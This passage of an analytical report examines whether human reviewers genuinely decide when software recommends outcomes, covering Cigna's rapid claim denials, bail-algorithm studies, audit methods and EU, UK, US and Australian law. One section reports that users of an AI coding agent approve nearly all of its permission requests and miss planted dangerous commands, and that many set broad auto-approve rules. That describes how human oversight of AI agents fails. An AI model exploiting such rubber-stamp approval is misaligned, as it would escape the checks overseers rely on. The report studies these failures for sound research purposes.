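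Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months in 2022, according to the documents, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Spending 15 minutes on each would have taken her about 15 years of full-time work. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records and signed denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor estimated that 50 denials took 10 seconds.

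Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse to screen the claim and a doctor to review it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test than to deny it. The cost of that review time therefore protected patients, even when no review took place. Once a denial cost almost nothing, small claims became worth denying. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. A company presentation estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna went ahead. In another document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

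In the capacity condition, Cigna brought L close to zero and then chose V to match. It did not start with more cases than its doctors could handle.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It stressed that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. In a press release, Cigna Healthcare (2023) describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap procedures, using software that is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. The Cigna Group adds that 94% of claims that go through the process are paid automatically, that its denials are less than 1% of all claims, and that most patients pay nothing extra, since providers in Cigna's network should not bill them for a denied service. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025)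 again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

These replies are compatible with most of what ProPublica reported. If the 94% figure holds for the same two months, the 300,000 denials would be the remaining 6% of about 5 million claims. Paying most claims automatically is a real benefit, but it does not show how the doctors handled the rest. Whether a program that matches codes counts as AI also matters little, because 1.2 seconds is equally short whatever software produced the recommendation. The real conflict between Cigna and its former employees is over whether the doctors examined the claims, and Cigna declined to give details about that.

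Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx in California, and a second class action is under way in Connecticut. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the California case to continue. Courthouse News reports that the judge found the claim of breach of fiduciary duty adequately pleaded and thought that having a medical director merely push a button would contradict the plain language of the insurance plan. A court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so the judge made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six plaintiffs lost part of their case because the judge agreed with Cigna that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper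 claim denial lawsuit*. Evidently, a patient can find it hard to establish which process turned her down. The two sides were still taking evidence in August 2026, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposes 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class.

### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents can present one person with a day's worth of approvals in an afternoon. An agent that writes software may ask for approval before it runs each command, and Mitchell and colleagues describe intermediate steps arriving faster than the user can meaningfully review them. They call it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a possible failure of multi-agent systems.

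*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This rate is hard to interpret by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless and someone who read each one carefully might also approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they are evidently able to say no. Plans come up less often than permission requests and cover many steps at once, and the user can compare them with what she wanted. But she may reject a plan only because she prefers another design, so the 39% rate is weak evidence that she would notice a danger.

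In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

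This is better evidence than the approval rate, because here approval was always the wrong answer. It also looks much like the low-prevalence effect, with one bad command among dozens of good ones. But the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have assumed that nothing could break. The post also does not say whether the position of the dangerous command was randomized. If it was not randomized, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, which now replaces most requests with the automated check.

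By June 2026, nearly half of those who used the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. An individual user with too many approvals can reduce V immediately by telling the agent to stop asking, but the reviewers in the benefits office have no such setting.

### What a short review time proves

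A person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. If a Cigna doctor spent only that long on a claim, she cannot have read the patient's file, and her sign-off cannot have drawn on anything in it. A short enough review time can therefore prove that a review was nominal, if we know the minimum a reviewer would have to read.

An average doesn't show how the doctors divided their time among claims. Cigna's figure would also be 1.2 seconds if they had signed 99% of the denials without looking and spent two minutes on each of the others. They might have chosen the claims that needed review, or picked them at random. Finding out would require the time spent on each claim and some idea of why the doctors chose to review the ones they did.

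The time spent on the final click also excludes earlier work. Former Cigna executives describe a list of procedures and diagnoses that a team drew up in advance. If doctors carefully considered which tests suit which illnesses, they exercised medical judgement about the rule, but not about the patient. Whether that is enough depends on what the rule leaves out. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent to them for denial lacked basic information such as race and gender.

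A fast denial may still be correct. A code that does not match may mean that the patient had a test she did not need. In a letter to Cigna quoted by ProPublica, a member of Congress inferred from a reversal rate of about 80% that PxDx might be making patients pay for care their insurance should cover. But that rate came from appeals about prior authorisation, a different process in which the insurer decides before treatment. It also covers only decisions that someone challenged, and people are more likely to challenge a decision when they have a good case. A fairer estimate of how often PxDx denials are wrong would come from having doctors review a random sample of them, with the whole file and enough time for each.

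More time does not guarantee a better answer either. One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial, saying that his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid the bill.

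## How to tell from the records who is deciding

Few organisations have a figure as damaging as Cigna's 1.2 seconds in their files. Offices and their critics are more likely to rely on the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the system's recommendation. An office that wants to prove its staff make the decisions will report how often they depart from the recommendation, and its critics will point out that such departures are rare.

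### What an agreement rate leaves open

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each follows 970 of them, an agreement rate of 97%. In the careful office, all 30 overrides replace wrong recommendations, so 20 errors remain. In the careless office, the overrides are random, so on average 1.5 replace a wrong recommendation and 28.5 replace a right one. Since the only choices are "pay" and "suspend", replacing a right recommendation creates a new error. The careless office ends up with 50 − 1.5 + 28.5 = 77 errors, more than the 50 it would have had with no review.

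If W is the number of wrong recommendations, O the number of overrides, and h the number of overrides that replace a wrong recommendation, then

errors remaining = W + O − 2h.

The agreement rate shows how often reviewers override recommendations, but not how often those overrides are right. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an office that agrees with 97% of them could be left with anywhere from 20 to 80 errors, depending on how many of its 30 overrides are right. Its reviewers reduce the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are right.

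Even h does not show whether the overrides did more good than harm, because one kind of error may be worse than the other. Suppose a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, and all 30 overrides change "suspend" to "pay". The good and the harm are then equal when only six overrides are right, because those six prevent harm equal to 24 missed overpayments and the other 24 each let one overpayment through.

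People can also agree with advice they have never seen. If the system and an officer each choose "pay" for 90% of claims, they will agree on 82% of claims even if both choose at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

### Agreement rates in the field

Three American studies of bail decisions measured how often judges agreed with the advice they saw, and two of them also measured agreement when the judge had not seen the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar trial of the same tool in four Utah counties. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a different tool in a large mid-Atlantic city, where every judge saw the advice. The percentages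 below follow from the figures in these studies and, for Dane County, from the case counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| Place | Cases | Agreement without seeing the advice | Agreement after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 1,891 | 70% | 76% |
| Utah | 9,855 | 42% | 48% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 37,855 | Not measured | 82% |

Showing judges the tool's advice raised agreement by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah, although the last column alone might suggest that the tool had much more influence in Dane County. Agreement levels differ mainly because of what the judges would have decided without the advice. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases, whereas in Dane County the tool's recommendations were usually harsher than the judges' decisions.

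Judges in the mid-Atlantic city followed 82% of the recommendations overall, but they followed 88% of those to release a defendant and only 46% of those to detain one.

An agreement rate also depends on how hard it is to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the program calculated a score from answers to fixed questions, and that the profile determined what help a person could apply for. HIIG, the research institute that published the article, notes that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

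A clerk who left nearly every profile unchanged would therefore have had a high agreement rate whatever she thought of the program. Many clerks probably had a low opinion of it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use, and the government decided to end the profiling.

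### Time, reasons and jumps at the cut-off

An office's own records contain better evidence than the agreement rate. The time an officer spends on each file can prove that she did not read it, as at Cigna, but only if the recorded time includes the moment when she decides. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail hearings generally last less than five minutes, but the judges usually decide beforehand from a written report, so timing the hearing would mostly measure how long it takes to announce the decision. A long review time is weak evidence that an officer read the file, because she may have left it open while doing something else.

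Written reasons can show that an officer had information that the model did not, as when she writes "the employer confirmed that the payslip belongs to another person". But she may have added the reason after making up her mind, and an office that asks for reasons only when officers override the model will have no such evidence about the other 97% of its cases.

People can also use outside facts badly. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges with worse results gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. These judges were clearly thinking for themselves, but doing so made their decisions worse.

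A jump in human decisions at the system's cut-off, like the one in Kentucky, is better evidence of influence. Suppose the benefits office's threshold is 0.8, and officers suspend 20% of the claims scored 0.79 but 85% of those scored 0.81. The claimants' circumstances can hardly explain the difference, so most of it must come from the displayed recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice changed from "release" to "detain".

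This test has gaps too. The judges in that city saw risk scores from 1 to 6, and a score of 6 for new crime automatically produced the advice to detain. Some of the 14-point fall may therefore be a response to the worse score, a problem that Albright also had to deal with. Officers may also rely on the prediction even when there is no jump at the cut-off. An officer who sees the probability might ignore the cut-off but rely completely on the probability, suspending claims more often as it rises. The test also doesn't cover cases far from the cut-off or show whether the officers were right to follow the advice.

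### Cases with a known answer

The careful and careless offices would be easy to tell apart if someone knew which recommendations were wrong. An auditor could start by rechecking the 30 overrides in each office, which would take seven and a half hours per office at 15 minutes a file. The auditor would find 30 good overrides in the careful office but only one or two in the careless one.

To find the errors that reviewers let through, the auditor needs to check a random sample of the 970 cases in which reviewers agreed with the system, because rechecking the overrides does not reveal these errors. About 2% of the 970 cases are wrong in the careful office and 5% in the careless one, so a sample of 200 would contain about four errors in the careful office and ten in the careless one. These numbers are so small that chance variation could easily obscure the difference. Checking the sample also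 takes 50 hours.

Sometimes a malfunction provides the known errors. Workers at a child maltreatment hotline were more likely to override recommendations that the system had calculated incorrectly, according to research by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova cited in an earlier version of the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022). The workers evidently had some basis besides the score for judging a case. An office can also plant errors, as Anthropic did when it showed its testers a dangerous command, provided the office stops the planted cases before anyone loses money.

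Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error the office planted. If the office plants payslips with the wrong name, the results will not show whether reviewers would notice a forged tenancy agreement. Reviewers who know about the test may also be more careful until it ends.

### Hiding the advice at random in Dane County

An institution can measure how much the advice changes decisions by showing it in randomly chosen cases and hiding it in the rest. Dane County did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner decided whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner received the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on them.

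The six-point rise in agreement in Dane County is therefore an estimate of the advice's effect. Its standard error is 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is a net figure, so some commissioners may have moved away from the advice while others moved towards it. Some of the effect may also have come through the lawyers. According to the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the prosecution and defence saw the advice in the same hearings and could have used it in their arguments. In Utah, by contrast, judges decided from files alone, without a hearing.

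Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the advice improved decisions. They judged each decision by what the arrestee would have done after release on a signature bond. Cash bail was a false positive if the arrestee would have stayed out of trouble, and a signature bond was a false negative if the arrestee was then rearrested. False positives are hard to measure because when the commissioner requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it.

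Random assignment gets around this. Let q be the share of arrestees who would be rearrested if they all received signature bonds. Let FN be the share who received one and were rearrested, and TN the share who received one and were not. Both FN and TN are in the records. The false positives are the remaining people who would have stayed out of trouble, (1 − q) − TN, so

error rate = FN + (1 − q) − TN.

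Nobody knows q, but the cases that came with advice were chosen at random, so q should be the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's therefore cancels it out. In an invented example, without the advice, 150 of every 1,000 arrestees are released and rearrested, and 600 are released and not rearrested. With the advice, the numbers are 145 and 595. The advice has prevented five mistaken releases and caused five unnecessary demands for bail, so the error rate has not changed.

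Similarly, among 1,891 real first arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the advice.

They then estimated how the PSA would have done alone. It decided no case alone in the trial, so the comparison gives a range instead of a single figure. Even so, the PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the human did. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a rearrest, the data favour the human. At lower ratios the data are inconclusive, and they do not favour the PSA at any ratio from 1/100 to 100. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each arrestee, was also harsher than the human. It is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

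These findings come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Griffin and colleagues summarise the full results, which are similar. When the score for new crime was 5 out of 6, commissioners gave signature bonds in 45% of cases if they saw the advice and 58% if they did not. But 28% of all arrestees in the group with advice were charged with or arrested for new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

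Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would have behaved differently because of the commissioner's decision. A tool can therefore influence decisions without affecting the outcomes its designers hoped to improve.

Opposite effects on different groups can also cancel out in an average. In the trial's preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found little overall effect on decisions, but some evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

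Randomisation can also understate the tool's influence when the same official sees advice in some cases and not in others. She may learn what the tool usually recommends and apply it even when the advice is hidden. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that this did not happen, and analysed only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and Dane County's data to explore how judges' biases can change the effect a trial measures.

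On 3 January 2020, Dane County started giving commissioners the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, as announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The trial's final results came four years later. By then, there was no longer a comparison group of cases decided without the PSA, so researchers could not use one to check whether the tool's influence had grown as commissioners got used to it.

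The modest effect in Dane County is consistent with the wider research on courts. Dyevre (2026) reviews that research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Whether bail judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had real authority, since they overrode the tool in 18% of cases. Angelova and colleagues tested whether those overrides made decisions more accurate. They had no randomised trial, and a judge might override the tool because she prefers to release more people, which does not make her better or worse at judging risk. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested.

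The judge had kept some of those 80 people in jail, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's shift system, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. As an invented example, suppose that among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives about 14%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released the whole group. The study repeated this calculation at many scores.

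The results depend on extending such lines correctly. Many judges released nearly everyone with low scores, so the lines usually did not have to extend far. Without an estimate of this kind, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The *Review of Economic Studies* has since published the study with the same main finding.

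This seems to contradict the Dane County finding that the human did better than the algorithm alone. However, the two studies made different comparisons, as well as covering different tools and places. In Dane County, the researchers judged the PSA by its final recommendation, so its harsh threshold counted against it. Angelova and colleagues left out the threshold and tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Both findings could therefore hold for the same tool.

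The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a person with the power to override it can improve decisions. These judges overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so their agreement rates would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

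Letting only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show reliably who they are. The successful judges had similar years of experience and political affiliations to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the facts that help, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, though their data do not show how well such training would work.

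### Aims other than accurate prediction

A judge whose overrides increase misconduct may have been trying to achieve something other than preventing it. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues another aim is still failing at her legal task. Their results were similar when they counted only missed court dates or only new crimes, and when they weighted kinds of misconduct by their social cost. In the 2022 version, they report that the less accurate judges also widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

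This reply is persuasive for the aims Angelova and colleagues tested, but it depends on the law being so narrow. They accept that the method is harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims at once.

Even if preventing crime is the only aim, a risk score does not show how bail would affect a defendant's chance of rearrest. Imai and colleagues therefore divide defendants into four groups: those who would be rearrested with or without bail, those who would not be rearrested in either case, those for whom bail would prevent a rearrest, and those for whom it would cause one.

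The accuracy measure in the Dane County trial counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be rearrested without it, including people whom bail would not deter. If Griffin and colleagues are right that only about 5% of arrestees can be deterred, then many of these "correct" decisions cost defendants money or kept them in jail without preventing anything. The measure would count a commissioner's decision to release such a person as an error, even though it might have been the better decision.

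Imai and colleagues propose scores that weigh the outcomes of each possible decision, including the harm of detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Someone must still decide how bad each outcome is, and they do not build such a score for use. No one can observe the same defendant both with and without bail, so their estimates depend on the assumption that the researchers have accounted for everything that influenced the judges. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most places, because the researchers obtained the files that the judges had read.

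The benefits office would face the same choice in an audit. An officer might change "suspend" to "pay" for a claimant who does have undeclared earnings, because the claimant's child is in hospital and losing the flat that week would be a disaster. An auditor who checks only for undeclared earnings would count this as a bad override, but whether it was bad depends on whether the office allows officers to consider hardship.

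## How the law separates decision support from decision

An auditor can estimate how much a system influences an office's decisions, but whether a claimant can object to that influence depends on when the law treats support for a decision as the decision itself. Courts faced a version of this question well before AI, because senior officials have long signed decisions that others prepared for them.

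### Officials who must decide for themselves

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the businesses that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required him to give them a full hearing first. The businesses complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and knew only what his staff had told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that, if this was true, they had not received the hearing the law required, because "the one who decides must hear."

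In *Morgan*, the Court allowed the Secretary's assistants to take, sift and analyse the evidence, but the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it. A benefits reviewer can do that with a list of the claimant's wages and declarations, even if software compiled it, but not if the reviewer sees only the word "suspend". *Morgan* in effect requires the holder of formal authority to exercise real authority too, but only where the law demands a full hearing, which many routine decisions do not need.

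The rule proved hard to enforce. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the businesses had already questioned the Secretary under oath about how he had studied the record. The Court disapproved, comparing this to questioning a judge about how he reached a judgment. American courts have since been reluctant to allow such questioning without strong evidence of bad faith. People can therefore have a right to have an official consider the evidence, but they usually cannot question the official to find out whether she did.

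The common law of England and several other countries forbids officials to act under dictation, which means that an official given a discretion by Parliament must not let someone else make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to allow this, but he refused because his policy was to give permission only if the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

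The housing minister could lawfully consult his colleague, and even agree with him often, but he was wrong to treat the colleague's objection as final. If a court applied the same reasoning to software, an office that forbade its reviewers to override the system would break the rule, but an office whose reviewers usually agreed with the system would not. Since the *Carltona* case of 1943, English law has also let civil servants use a minister's powers in the minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. That case was about officials, so it does not settle whether a minister may give the same powers to a program.

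A requirement of human thought can also work against the person affected. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer entered details into a template system, which produced a letter offering to settle Mr Pintarich's debt, including the estimated interest, for a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

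The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter looked like a decision to waive the interest, but nobody had made one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as automation changed how agencies make decisions.

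Under the majority's reasoning, an agency might be able to disown what its software tells people. A claimant whose housing support stopped without any human thought might have no decision to appeal against. Legislatures can prevent this by stating that the software makes the decision and who is responsible for it. Australian social security law openly delegates decisions in this way, by treating a computer's decision as one made by the head of the department.

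### Article 22 and meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, which clearly includes a decision to withdraw housing support.

The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

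Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection regulators say in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that organisations cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", so a click by a person is not enough in itself. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the regulators treat the decision as solely automated.

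The test applies to each decision, not to a department's procedures as a whole. If the five reviewers in the benefits office examine 120 claims properly and approve the other 880 unread, the office makes about 880 solely automated decisions a day, although its files record a human decision in all 1,000. If they instead spend 1.8 minutes on each claim, the answer is less clear, because they have the authority to change every recommendation but can hardly consider all the relevant data. The guidelines describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but not how long a review should take or how often she should disagree.

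### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

Article 22 is easiest to apply when one organisation both processes the data and makes the decision. In consumer lending, two organisations usually share this work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay, and banks use this score when they decide whether to lend.

After a bank refused her a loan, a woman known in the case as OQ asked SCHUFA to give her information about her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She sued the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether producing the score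 could itself count as a decision.

A probability of repayment is a prediction, not a lending decision, so SCHUFA's description of its role was accurate but incomplete. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied for a loan, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". In December 2023, the Court of Justice held (C-634/21) that producing such a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

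The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. Under SCHUFA's reading, the rules on automated decisions did not require the agency to explain the score, because the agency did not make the decision. The bank did, but it could not explain a calculation it had never seen, so OQ could have been unable to learn the reasons from either organisation. Treating the score as a decision places the duty to explain on the agency, which has the information. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a form that person can understand.

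How strongly a bank must rely on the score remains unclear. "Almost all cases" described the facts in Wiesbaden and did not set a minimum, so a bank that refuses 80% of applicants with poor scores cannot tell from the judgment whether it meets the test. The refusal rate is also, like any agreement rate, weak evidence of reliance, because a bank that examines each applicant's income and debts might refuse just as many for good reasons of its own.

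The same score could also count as a decision if one bank simply follows it and as mere information if another makes its own assessment. SCHUFA's duties would then depend on how its customers use the score, which SCHUFA may not know.

The Court also did not say how Article 22 applies when a single organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision. If an officer at the benefits office signs the decision, the office could argue that this is the human involvement Article 22 requires. A claimant could reply that the score had settled the matter before the officer saw it. The Court's concern about people avoiding Article 22 by splitting a process into stages supports the claimant. But the gap in protection is smaller in her case, because the office that makes the decision also has the information about how the score was calculated.

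### The AI Act and material influence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 asks about the system's effect before it asks about the reviewer. It lists sensitive uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and treats systems for these uses as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making. To qualify, the system must do one of four kinds of work:

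- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating a document.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her finances or behaviour, and the benefits office's model does this. Genuine human review can take the office's decisions outside GDPR Article 22, but the high-risk rules still apply.

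The exemption's weak point is that the provider makes the first assessment, before selling the system, and may not know how its customers will work. A tool that prepares case summaries may have little influence where officers also read the file, but a great deal where they read only the summary. A provider that concludes a listed system is not high-risk must document its reasons. The 2024 text also required providers to register the systems they considered exempt, which at least lets outsiders see them. The Commission proposed deleting this duty, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026).

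For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is doubtful whether people can perform all these duties in practice, and neither article sets a maximum caseload.

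Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU adopted these amendments on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, 2026).

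### The proposal to reword Article 22

The GDPR's test may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that it would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a provision that sets out when an organisation may make them.

The change of form might matter less than it appears, because the three permitted cases would stay much as they are and regulators already treat Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The contract exception would change more, since the Commission's text would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A customer can currently object that a lender with loan officers does not need to automate its refusals. The new wording would remove most of that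 objection and one reason for a lender to keep a human in the process.

The member states resisted the Commission's proposal from the start. The Council of the EU responded in February with a draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that this draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. *Datenschutz-Reform*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, likewise says that the Council wanted to delete the proposal and keep the existing ban. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated, in the recitals that explain the law, people's right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions.

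The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarise its GDPR amendments, including new rules on training AI and on data that identify people only by a code. Neither mentions a change to Article 22. This suggests the Council kept its February position on that article, although the summaries may have omitted a change.

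Parliament has not yet taken a position. A draft report that two of its committees published in June 2026 largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since had more than 1,000 amendments to the package to consider, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (netzpolitik.org, 2026), Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February. Negotiations with the Council will follow, and the present Article 22 applies until they succeed.

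### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new law still tests whether a decision is solely automated, but now defines this as having no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement. This power could make the law more certain, or could let a minister declare a minimal review sufficient.

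Under EU law, an organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it can automate a significant decision. The larger change is that the UK now generally allows such automation if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

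In its guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider the available input data and take other factors into account. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat the decisions as solely automated. An office that asks officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one, as the Home Office reportedly does with IPIC, would have little evidence that they had assessed the recommendations they accepted.

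### California

California's privacy agency regulates automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They define this as a business using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties that include notifying people and, with exceptions, letting them opt out.

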